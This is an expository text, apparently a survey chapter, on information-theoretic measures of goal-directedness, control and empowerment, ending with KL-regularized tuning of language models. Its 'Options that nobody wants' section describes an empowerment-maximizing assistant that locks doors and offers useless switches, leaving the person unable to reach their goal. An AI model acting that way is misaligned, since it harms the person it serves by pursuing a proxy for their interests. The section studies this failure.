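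A model may also act sensibly on mistaken beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls. They measured the share of its moves that were optimal, the entropy of its moves, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its moves and the optimal policy. This divergence is the average relative entropy of the two distributions from their midpoint. About 97% of moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs.

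The researchers then trained a separate small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps were blurred, but on average 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many failures may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is only correlational so far, since changing the internal activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves.

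Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will reveal its goals, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier could not tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with the activity of a single large model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, as it wrote programs in several steps. They looked for a signal that appears before the model begins a step, lasts while it carries the step out, and can lead to different actions in different settings. They found one in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. From this signal they could obtain a description of the next step, such as checking for palindromes, about 60% of the time at the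 end of the previous line, and over 90% of the time a few tokens later. When they copied the signal into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in up to 96% of cases. (Another language model judged the matches and also accepted partial ones.)

The model still worked well when the researchers blocked all 122 of these heads from reading the task, and failed only when they blocked 250, so it also keeps the information elsewhere. Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and recomputes what remains to be done, rather than carrying its goal forward from one token to the next.

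By contrast, *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a score for use in regulation. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The score would be the average of these ratings, and it would use neither information theory nor the model's internal activity. Nobody has yet tested whether different evaluators would agree.

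## Entropy removed from the environment, and the information it requires

Maximum entropy goal-directedness starts from a goal and tests how well that goal predicts what a system does. We can also measure steering without naming a goal, by how much a system narrows the range of states the world may end up in. If a ball is equally likely to start in any of eight boxes and a machine always moves it to box 8, the entropy of the ball's position falls from 3 bits to 0.

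Some ways of removing entropy require no knowledge of the environment. Ear plugs, for example, dampen any sound that arrives. They follow a blind policy, one whose actions do not depend on the state of the environment. Noise-cancelling headphones follow a sighted policy, because they pick up the incoming sound and play its inverse. Control engineers call blind policies open-loop control and sighted policies closed-loop control. According to a theorem from physics, the extra entropy that a sighted policy can remove, compared with a blind one, is at most the information it has about the environment.

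### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state of the environment before the action, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. The environment's dynamics are a fixed set of probabilities for Y given X and A. The theorem states that, for any policy,

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

Here I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, and B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of entropy that a policy removes beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information about the starting state.

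The physicists Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved this by treating the environment and its controller as parts of a larger closed system whose total entropy cannot change. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a more elementary proof for environments with finitely many states and a single step of change:

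1. Take only the occasions on which the policy chooses one particular action a. On those occasions, the environment responds exactly as it would to a blind policy that always chose a, starting from the distribution of X given a. By the definition of B, H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B.
2. Average over the actions, weighting each by how often the policy chooses it. This gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B, where H(X|A) is the average entropy of X once the action is known.
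3. Knowing the action cannot increase the entropy of the final state on average, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B.
4. Add I(X;A), which equals H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides. The result is the theorem.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the environment is a single bit. Action 0 leaves the bit alone and action 1 flips it, so Y is the exclusive-or of X and A, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Both actions only relabel the states, so B is zero, and a blind policy that chooses between them at random can only add entropy. A policy that copies the bit (A = X) always sets it to 0. If the bit starts as a fair coin, this policy removes 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the theorem allows it to remove with 1 bit of information.

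If the policy's sensor is wrong 20% of the time, the action has 0.28 bits of information about a fair coin, and the policy removes 0.28 bits of entropy. If the bit instead starts as 0 with probability 0.8, the sensor still supplies 0.18 bits, but the policy gains nothing from them. The final state is 1 whenever the sensor is wrong, so its entropy is 0.72 bits, the same as at the start. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every action changes the entropy by the same amount, a policy achieves the full entropy reduction its information allows only if the final state is independent of the action.

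The theorem also gives a minimum cost for holding an unstable system in place. Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, a formula that produces each number from the previous one,

next x = rx(1 − x).

For many values of r the sequence is chaotic, so small differences between starting points grow. At r = 3.7825, a small interval of possible values stretches by a factor of about 1.5 on average at each step, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. A controller that makes small adjustments to r therefore needs at least 0.59 bits of information per step to keep x within a fixed interval, and its sensor must locate x to within about two-thirds of the interval's width. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories for each of four target points, a controller with a rounding sensor came close to this limit. The same controller did clearly worse with a sensor that added random noise. Leighton, Betancourt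 and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Required for Feedback Control*, derive a similar lower bound on the rate at which a controller needs information to bring a noisy system to a target steady state.

### A guessing game

*Proof Explained*, an exposition of the theorem for agent theorists, tests the bound on a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player aims to minimize the entropy of the output.

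For this game B is 1 bit. A blind player who always enters 11111 achieves this reduction when the computer is equally likely to start with 00000 or 11111, because the output is then always 00000. Suppose instead that a player sees the first four digits of the computer's string, copies them, and guesses that the last digit is 1. The output entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. By the theorem, the player must have at least 1.17 bits of information, and in fact has 4.

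Most of the shortfall comes from step 3 of the proof, because the output often reveals what the player entered. If we stop at step 2 and use H(Y|A) instead of H(Y), the guaranteed minimum rises to about 3.1 bits. But this requires us to observe the player's actions as well as the environment, and then we could probably calculate the mutual information directly. The theorem is most useful when we can see what happens to the environment but not how the policy works.

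*Proof Explained* gives a case in which the inequality is false if B is misread as the best that a blind policy could do from the same starting distribution. The case changes the rules so that a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. The computer starts with one of only two strings, each with probability 1/2. A player who sees the string always matches it, and so removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. A blind player can do no better than guess one of the two. Half of these guesses are wrong, so the output entropy is 3.48 bits, and the blind player has added 2.48 bits. The sighted player therefore does 3.48 bits better than the blind one with only 1 bit of information.

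With the correct definition, B is zero in this game. A blind player adds no entropy if, for example, the computer always starts with the same known string, and no starting distribution allows a blind player to remove any. The theorem then permits a reduction of up to 1 bit, which is what the sighted player achieves. One bit of information can thus be worth much more than one bit when we compare policies from the same starting point. (A similar conjecture, about how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock, also turned out to be false.)

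### Narrow outcomes can be bad outcomes

A machine that always leaves the ball in box 1 removes 3 bits of entropy, and so does a machine that always leaves it in box 8, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which outcomes have them. If higher boxes are better, Yudkowsky's measure gives the first machine 0 bits and the second 3 bits. Code length under a utility function also depends on which outcomes occur, because it contains a second term for how far they are from the preferred ones.

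A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a narrow distribution can be centered anywhere, so nobody would call minimizing entropy regulation. The reply was that low entropy is often necessary for a goal but not sufficient. A thermostat that lets a room vary between −25°C and 75°C may keep the average at 25°C, but a better thermostat keeps the temperature close to 25°C. Touchette and Lloyd similarly called the ability to limit entropy "a prerequisite to control".

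That is true of a thermostat's goal but not of every goal. In some poker situations, the best strategy is to raise, call or fold with fixed probabilities, because opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing. A player who removed the entropy from these choices would play worse. To cover goals like this, we need to compare whole distributions, and relative entropy is the natural tool.

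### The do-divergence theorem

The do-divergence theorem compares an agent with a blind copy of itself. The agent observes O, chooses an action A on the basis of O, and the two together produce an outcome Y. The blind copy takes each action as often as the agent does overall, but pays no attention to O. In the notation of causal models, where "do" marks an intervention, the outcomes of the blind copy have the distribution P(Y|do(A)). The theorem is

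KL(P(Y) || P(Y|do(A))) ≤ I(A;O).

The proof compares the joint distribution of O, A and Y for the agent with the one for its blind copy. Both distributions have the same probabilities for O, and for Y given O and A. They differ only in that the agent chooses A with probability P(A|O) and the copy with probability P(A). The other terms cancel, so the relative entropy between the joint distributions is the average of log(P(A|O)/P(A)), which is the mutual information between O and A. The data-processing inequality guarantees that discarding O and A, leaving only Y, does not increase the relative entropy.

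The theorem's main example is a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A wall with a tiny door divides a container of gas. A demon opens the door when a molecule approaches from the left and shuts it when one approaches from the right. Eventually all n molecules are on the right. This appears to break the second law of thermodynamics, because the entropy of the gas has fallen and someone could extract work by letting it expand again.

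If a demon opened and shut the door equally often without looking, each molecule would have about a 1/2 chance of ending up on the right. All n molecules would end up there with probability 2^(−n), so the sorted gas differs from the blind result by n bits. The demon's actions must therefore share at least n bits of information with its observations.

The physicist Rolf Landauer had explained the paradox by arguing that storing information increases entropy, but critics pointed out that his derivation assumes the second law. The do-divergence and Touchette-Lloyd theorems assume only probability theory. Physics is needed to convert the bits into energy. Touchette and Lloyd calculate that each bit of information lets a controller draw at most kT ln 2 of additional heat from its surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹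 joules.

We can apply the do-divergence theorem to the player who sees four of the five digits and compare the result with the Touchette-Lloyd bound. The player has 4 bits of information in every case.

| Effect of a wrong guess | Computer's possible strings | Touchette-Lloyd minimum, bits | Do-divergence minimum, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is the computer's string | All 32 | 1.17 | 1.64 |
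| Output is the computer's string | The 16 that end in 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Output is random | All 32 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Output is random | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 | 4 |

The do-divergence minimum is at least as high as the Touchette-Lloyd minimum in all four cases, but it can be lower in other cases. Suppose the bit in the one-bit environment is 0 with probability 0.8 and the policy copies it. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem then gives a minimum of 0.72 bits, which equals the actual amount of information, while the do-divergence theorem gives 0.56 bits.

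The two theorems also differ in that the Touchette-Lloyd theorem gives the minimum information that a result requires, whereas the do-divergence theorem gives a minimum for the information that a particular policy has. Suppose the bit in the one-bit environment starts as a fair coin flip, and we add a button that resets it to 0. A policy that ignores the button and copies the bit still has 1 bit of information, and the do-divergence theorem detects it. The Touchette-Lloyd minimum falls to zero, because a blind policy that always presses the button does just as well.

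The do-divergence theorem does not involve a goal. Its divergence measures how much observation changed the outcome, for better or worse, so a demon that gathered all the molecules on the left would have the same n bits.

### Closeness to a goal

The proof of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem also works if we replace the fall in entropy with the rise in relative entropy from any fixed distribution. The limit therefore applies to any policy that drives the world away from some reference, such as a default. Driving the world toward a target is harder to analyze because of step 3. When we mix the results of several actions, the overall distribution is never farther from the target than the separate results are on average. For example, if the target is the distribution of a fair coin, a policy can match it by producing heads half the time and tails otherwise, even though each result is far from the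 target.

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a theorem that covers this case. In it, a goal is a target distribution g over outcomes, which may be different for each state of the environment. In the poker example, the state is the player's hand and the target is the best mixture of raising, calling and folding with that hand. A policy's loss is the average over states of

KL(g(Y|X) || P(Y|X)),

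where P(Y|X) gives the outcome probabilities that the policy actually produces. The target comes first, so a policy has infinite loss if it rules out an outcome that the goal requires.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and outcomes. The dynamics and the policy can both be random. If L is the lowest loss that any blind policy can achieve and ε is the loss of the policy we are studying, then

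I(X;A) ≥ L − ε − C√ε,

where C depends only on the probabilities of the states. A policy that meets the goal exactly needs at least L bits of information. (The full theorem also allows a baseline that sees part of the state. In that case, the bound applies to the information that the policy has beyond what the baseline sees.)

The proof uses the same blind copy as the do-divergence theorem, but compares outcomes separately in each state. Averaged over states, the relative entropy between the agent's action probabilities and the copy's is I(X;A). By the data-processing inequality, the average relative entropy between their outcome distributions is no larger. If the agent meets the goal exactly, its outcome distribution is the target, so the average relative entropy between outcome distributions is the copy's loss. No blind policy has a loss below L, so L ≤ I(X;A).

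If the agent only approximates the target, Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between the actual and target outcome probabilities in terms of the square root of their relative entropy. This bound produces the C√ε term.

Suppose it rains with probability 1/2, and someone has to go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it does not. Staying at home counts as failure. The best blind policy takes the umbrella half the time and has a loss of 1 bit. A policy that makes the right choice 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.014 bits. With C calculated from the steps of the proof, the theorem guarantees that this second policy has at least 0.76 bits of information about the weather. If the person always goes out, so that every mistake is a wrong choice about the umbrella, the actual amount is 0.92 bits.

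In this example, the policy's loss is 0.99 bits below the best blind loss, which is more than the 0.92 bits of information the policy has. The rule of one bit of improvement per bit of information, which holds for entropy, is therefore slightly wrong here, and the formula needs some correction.

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem guarantees nothing here. A blind policy can remove the whole bit of entropy by staying at home, which always fails, so B is larger than the reduction that the successful policy achieves. When the definition includes the goal, a policy that always fails is no longer the baseline for comparison.

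The baseline L is also easier to calculate than B, which involves every possible starting distribution. To calculate L, we can start with all actions equally likely and repeatedly increase the probability of actions that lead to outcomes the current policy produces less often than the goal calls for. After n rounds, the loss exceeds L by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, divided by n. This works if each outcome the goal calls for can result from at least one action.

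### The difficulty with expected utility

Most theories of agents describe goals with utility functions, so the obvious next step is to prove a theorem about gains in expected utility. *Proof Explained* lists this as an open problem, and *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* suggests it as a possible project.

One commenter tried replacing entropy with the average code length that corresponds to a utility function, and kept the definition of B. The resulting inequality is true but useless, because even without the information term, no sighted policy can exceed B. A policy's gain in expected utility is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so it can't exceed the largest gain of any single pair. B already includes a blind policy that achieves this gain by always taking that action from that starting state.

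For example, suppose a safe opens only with the right password, and opening it is worth one unit of utility. If the password is certain to be "swordfish" in the starting distribution, a blind policy that always enters "swordfish" gains the full unit, so B is 1. A thief who has discovered the password by other means cannot gain more.

Entropy avoids this problem because a starting state that is certain has no entropy to remove, so B gains nothing by choosing one. Expected utility, however, is linear in the probabilities, so the choice of starting state can give a blind policy everything information would have provided.

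If we fix the starting distribution instead, information can help, but how much depends on the stakes. A person who learns which of two envelopes contains a prize gains half the prize's value on average. The information is 1 bit whether the prize is a dollar or a million dollars, so the number of bits alone cannot limit the gain. The 2026 theorem fixes the distribution of states and avoids the problem of units by measuring loss in bits, but its goal is a target distribution rather than a utility function.

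### Information about the environment and world models

If a policy removes much more entropy than B, or comes much closer to a target distribution than any blind policy could, its actions must depend on the state of the environment. We can conclude this without looking inside the system if we know the dynamics well enough to calculate the baseline.

An agent can have information without removing any entropy. In the first version of the guessing game, a player who sees the whole string and enters the opposite of every digit has all 5 bits of information but removes no entropy, because the guess never matches. Information about the current state is also different from knowledge of the dynamics, which determines whether an action is appropriate. In the one-bit environment, a wire from the sensor to the switch is enough for perfect control, though it does not model anything in the ordinary sense.

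The good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) is often cited as proof that a successful controller must contain a model. It applies to a regulator that sees the state of a system and acts to minimize the entropy of an output. If such a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy without unnecessary randomness, its action is a deterministic function of the system's state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result to a regulator that sees only part of the system. That regulator must respond in the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state.

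Such a regulator behaves as if it first worked out those probabilities and then acted on them, and it has a model only in this sense. The function can even be constant, with the same action for every observation. According to the post, the theorem is about the relation between inputs and outputs, so it does not determine what happens in between.

Drawing stronger conclusions about an environment's dynamics requires stronger assumptions about the agent's performance. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) considers an agent that acts repeatedly and maximizes a reward that depends on the state. If the environment has n states and m actions, and the prior over its dynamics is uniform, the optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits of information about the dynamics. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits, the same number needed to list one action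 for each state. The result does not establish what form this information takes in the agent.

Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can generalize to a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that we can extract this model from the agent's policy. Their argument relies on competence at many different goals, which a single reduction in entropy cannot establish.

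## Control as channel capacity: empowerment and bits of steering

A machine that always leaves the ball in the same box removes entropy but allows no choice of result. Another way to measure control is to count the results an agent could choose between. If a dial has eight settings and each sends the ball to a different box, whoever holds the dial has 3 bits of control, regardless of which setting they use or which box they prefer.

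### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's actions as the input to a channel and its later sensor reading as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel,

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S),

where A₁ to Aₙ are n successive actions, S is the sensor reading after the last one, and the maximum is over all probabilities for the sequence of actions. Empowerment is zero if nothing the agent does affects what it senses. If it can reliably bring about N results that it can tell apart, empowerment is log N. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it as an all-purpose aim for animals and robots that have no more specific one. Money and social status are useful for many different purposes, for example, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves open.

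In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), the same researchers calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step, the agent moves to one of the four neighboring squares or stays still, and its sensor reports its position. It can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Its 25 two-step action sequences lead to only 13 squares because, for example, going left and then right has the same result as staying still. Two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. In n steps the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, which gives about 5.93 bits for five steps.

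Noise reduces these values. Suppose each action works with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent to one of the other four squares at random. If the agent chooses all five actions equally often, its final position has 2.32 bits of entropy, but 1.12 of them come from the noise. One-step empowerment is the remaining 1.20 bits. When some actions are noisier than others, the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are unequal. If an agent can only stay, which always works, or try to move right, which fails half the time, its empowerment is 0.32 bits, and it reaches this value by trying to move 2/5 of the time.

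These probabilities are used only to calculate the capacity. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment — an Introduction* that these differ from the agent's actual action probabilities. On the noiseless grid, an agent that never moves and one that always heads for food to its left both have 2.32 bits of empowerment.

Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. Near an immovable box on the grid, five-step empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits because the box blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits because the agent can influence the box's final position as well as its own. But if the sensor does not register the movable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as it would be without the box.

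### Steering toward a random goal

In these examples, the agent chooses all its actions in advance. John Wentworth proposed a variant in which it can observe something first. Someone gives the agent a random goal G, in the form of a long string of fair random bits. The agent observes O and chooses an action A on the basis of both G and O. The action and O then produce the outcome Y. The number of bits of steering is the maximum of

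I(G; Y)

over all ways of choosing actions. It is the most that an onlooker who sees only the outcome could learn about the goal. If the agent cannot observe O, this is the ordinary capacity of the channel from A to Y.

In Touchette and Lloyd's one-bit example, the outcome is 0 if the agent's action matches a fair coin and 1 if it doesn't. The agent has 1 bit of steering if it can see the coin and none if it can't, so one observed bit adds one bit of steering. Wentworth conjectured that n observed bits can never add more than n bits of steering.

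The conjecture is false. Suppose a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million bits. The agent submits a password guess and a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and a string of zeros otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2^(−50), so it has about a billionth of a bit of steering, while an agent that has seen the password has a million bits.

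Observing a single bit can add more than one bit of steering. Suppose the eight-setting dial works only if a switch is in the correct one of two positions. Otherwise, the ball falls on the floor. An agent that has to guess the position succeeds half the time, so it has 1.5 bits of steering. An agent that knows the position can choose any box or the floor, which gives it log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

People who discussed the counterexample suspected that each observed bit can roughly double the amount of steering, but they did not prove a limit. We can work one out here from the chain rule for mutual information. Let O consist of n fair random bits, and let C be the steering available to an agent that observes them and C₀ the steering available to one that does not. The second agent can guess O at random and then do what the first agent would do if the guess were correct. This works with probability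 2^(−n). If the onlooker were also told whether the guess was correct, they would learn at least C/2^n bits about the goal. This hint can't be worth more than its own entropy, h(2^(−n)), where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Therefore C₀ ≥ C/2^n − h(2^(−n)), or

C ≤ 2^n C₀ + 2^n h(2^(−n)).

The last term is always less than n + 1.45 bits. Each observed bit can therefore double what the agent could do without looking, and add a little more. The password example almost reaches this limit, because 50 doublings turn a billionth of a bit into a million bits.

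None of this contradicts the Touchette-Lloyd bound, by which each bit of entropy removed beyond what a blind policy can remove requires a bit of information. That bound applies to one policy at a time. An agent with the password and one particular message to send makes the outcome certain. But an agent without the password makes it almost certain too, since the outcome is nearly always a string of zeros. That outcome has only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of entropy, so knowing the password lets an agent remove hardly any more. Steering is a difference between two entropies,

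I(G; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|G),

and it is large when the outcome is predictable for each goal but varies widely between goals. To someone who doesn't know the goal, the outcome of perfect steering in this example has a million bits of entropy.

A critic objected that most of the world does not work like a lock. Wentworth replied that a few bits of knowledge often have large effects. For example, knowing which catalyst to use makes it possible to produce fertilizer in bulk. That is knowledge of the laws of nature, but the conjecture concerns observations of the current state and assumes that the agent already knows how the environment works. One participant tried counting both kinds of knowledge in a toy world made of bits that change by reversible rules. The rules of a lock, written out in full, took more bits than an agent could steer by using the lock. But the rules were so regular that a short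 program could replace them, so counting both kinds of knowledge doesn't save the conjecture.

### Plasticity and empowerment

An agent's observations also influence its actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure this influence and call it plasticity. Ordinary mutual information between actions and observations would not separate the two directions of influence, so they use directed information,

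I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁),

which adds up how much the actions so far help to predict each new observation, beyond what earlier observations already reveal. This is the agent's empowerment when it follows a particular policy, and its maximum over policies is empowerment as a capacity. Plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions.

An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof only requires swapping the names, because the environment's outputs are the agent's observations. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice. An agent therefore has no empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions.

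The stated trade-off has more content. By a conservation law that James and Peter Massey proved in 2005, the directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between the two sequences. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. If there are two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, empowerment and plasticity over the same ten steps therefore add up to at most 10 bits. (The formula printed in the paper counts one step too few. For a single step it gives a limit of zero, although a switch can control a light completely.)

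Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms in between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

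The theorem limits how much information flows between one agent and one environment, but it does not limit their capacities. Suppose an agent always copies the last observation, and its environment always copies the last action. Another agent could control this environment completely, and another environment could control this agent completely, so both capacities are as high as possible. When these two interact, however, nothing varies and no information flows. The theorem therefore does not imply that an agent that adapts easily must have fewer options.

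Plasticity can also be zero while an agent is learning. Abel and colleagues show that it is always zero in a deterministic environment, because the agent's earlier actions determine what it will observe. By this measure, a student who learns from a printed textbook has no plasticity. Abel and colleagues suggest instead measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or internal state, which could detect such learning if the agent remembers only part of its past.

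### Bits per joule

Two robots with the same empowerment may use very different amounts of energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) defines empowerment per joule as the maximum ratio of the information that actions convey to the average energy they use. Information theorists call this kind of ratio capacity per unit cost.

The ratio is very sensitive to actions that use no energy. Suppose pulling a lever takes 1 joule, leaving it alone takes none, and a sensor always detects whether the agent pulled it. An agent that pulls the lever half the time conveys 1 bit for 0.5 joules, or 2 bits per joule. If it pulls the lever only 1% of the time, it conveys 0.08 bits for 0.01 joules, or 8 bits per joule. The ratio grows without limit as pulls become rarer.

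Takahashi and Hayashi warn about free actions, and they require average energy use to be positive when it is measured above a do-nothing baseline. Every agent that ever pulls the lever meets this requirement, so it does not help here. Two of their other recommendations do help. The first is to count all the energy the system uses. If the machine uses 1 joule per step even when idle, the best ratio is 0.69 bits per joule, reached by pulling the lever on 38% of steps. The second is to fix an energy budget and find the highest empowerment it allows. For the lever without idle energy use, this is 0.47 bits at 0.1 joules and 1 bit at 0.5 joules.

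They also propose measuring learning by the number of bits an agent acquires about its environment per joule. At room temperature, physics limits this to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat released, provided the agent reuses its memory and the energy needed to reset it is included. They offer the same figure for control only as a rough guide.

Real systems fall far short of it. In the paper's example, a language model with 1 billion parameters encodes a billion tokens of text in about 450 million fewer bits than one with 410 million parameters. Training the larger model takes an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. This figure is useful only for comparisons on the same test, since a text twice as long would double it.

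### Options that nobody wants

Some researchers have suggested that AI assistants should maximize the empowerment of the people they help, so the assistants don't have to guess what those people want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how this can go wrong. In one of their examples, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. An assistant can either unlock the doors, or lock them and switch on a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step, the person can flip one switch or wait.

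| What the assistant offers | Empowerment over the whole course of events, bits | Empowerment over the final state, bits | Information about the person's goal, bits | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 | 2.32 | 2 | 1 |

The switches allow 8³ = 512 sequences of events, while the doors allow only 13, since the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps or stay outside. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would therefore switch on the board and leave the person unable to enter any room. The original definition of empowerment, which uses the final state, leads to the same choice.

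Wentworth's variant avoids this mistake by counting information about the goal, but it can score a device that never achieves the goal as highly as one that usually does. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a device brings about the intended one with probability 0.9 and otherwise visibly fails. The result then carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. If someone swaps the wires so that each command has the other's effect, the result still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

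Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these quantities nevertheless have a fixed order:

minimum set by success rate ≤ information about the goal ≤ directed information from actions ≤ empowerment.

Here empowerment is the version that covers the whole course of events and lets the person respond to what they see. The minimum comes from Fano's inequality, which connects information to the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no two of which can be met together, and the person succeeds with average probability c, which is at least 1/N. An onlooker who guesses the goal from which one was met will be right at least that often, so the course of events must carry at least

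log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

bits about the goal. For the working device, this is 0.53 bits. The second inequality holds because goals can affect events only through actions, and the third because empowerment is a maximum over all policies.

The order depends on including everything the person can see in the course of events. In the earlier coin example, an onlooker who sees only the outcome can learn the whole one-bit goal, even though the action alone gives no information about the outcome.

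Empowerment and information about the goal are often highest in different situations, even without useless switches or crossed wires. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the two were highest in the same state only 58% of the time. High empowerment therefore does not guarantee that a person can get what they want, though a high success rate does guarantee a certain amount of empowerment.

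### How finely to distinguish results

Empowerment also depends on which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The results are the same if we look only at the page, but different if we include what the reader feels. They define results by what the agent's own sensors register, so a better sensor can raise empowerment even if the agent's effect on the world stays the same.

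With continuous quantities, the value can be infinite because it grows without limit as measurements become more precise. If a robot can place an object anywhere along a one-meter track, a sensor that resolves centimeters gives 100 positions, or 6.6 bits, and one that resolves millimeters gives 10 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the capacity finite by adding noise to the sensor. Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to report the resolution and hold it fixed when they compare systems.

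Holding the resolution fixed makes a comparison consistent, but the choice of resolution can still decide the result. Suppose a second robot can place an object anywhere in a 10-centimeter square. At a resolution of 5 centimeters, the robot with the track has 20 positions and the second robot has 4. At 1 centimeter, both have 100. At 1 millimeter, the second robot has more, with 10,000 positions to the first robot's 1,000.

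A list of possible goals removes some of this arbitrariness, because information about which of N goals someone is pursuing cannot exceed log N, however precise the sensor. But someone has to write the list, and empowerment was meant to make that unnecessary.

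## Relative entropy from a reference policy in language model training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so it is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. Developers first train the model on a large body of text and then tune it toward a reward, a score for how good each response is. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from examples to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers usually measure how much optimization the tuning has applied by KL(π||π_ref), the relative entropy of the tuned policy π from the original one, the reference policy π_ref, averaged over prompts. If the original model gives a response with probability 1/1000 and the tuned model gives it with probability 1/10, the log ratio of the two probabilities is 6.6 bits.

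The reference policy serves as the default distribution, which is known because developers still have the original language model and can calculate the probability it gives to any response. To estimate the relative entropy, they draw responses from the tuned model and average the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the original's. This measures the change in the text rather than in its consequences. By the data-processing inequality, the consequences can depart from their default by at most as much as the text does, and they may depart by much less.

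Developers usually try to keep the relative entropy from the reference policy small. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a policy close to the reference largely preserves the original model's abilities. Another reason is that a reward model is more reliable for responses like the ones it was trained on.

### The exponentially tilted policy

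A common training objective is to maximize

E_π[r] − KL(π||π_ref)/β,

where r is the reward, relative entropy is in nats, and β determines how much departure from the reference a unit of reward is worth. The best policy is the exponentially tilted one,

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where y is a response and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, we substitute π_β into the definition of relative entropy, which shows that the objective for any policy π equals

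(log Z)/β − KL(π||π_β)/β.

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π_β. The policy π_β has the exponential form that the maximum entropy principle gives when the average reward is fixed.

For example, suppose a model gives two answers to a question equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. If β = 2, the tilted policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.88 and the penalty for departing from the reference is 0.16, so its net value is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for the original model.

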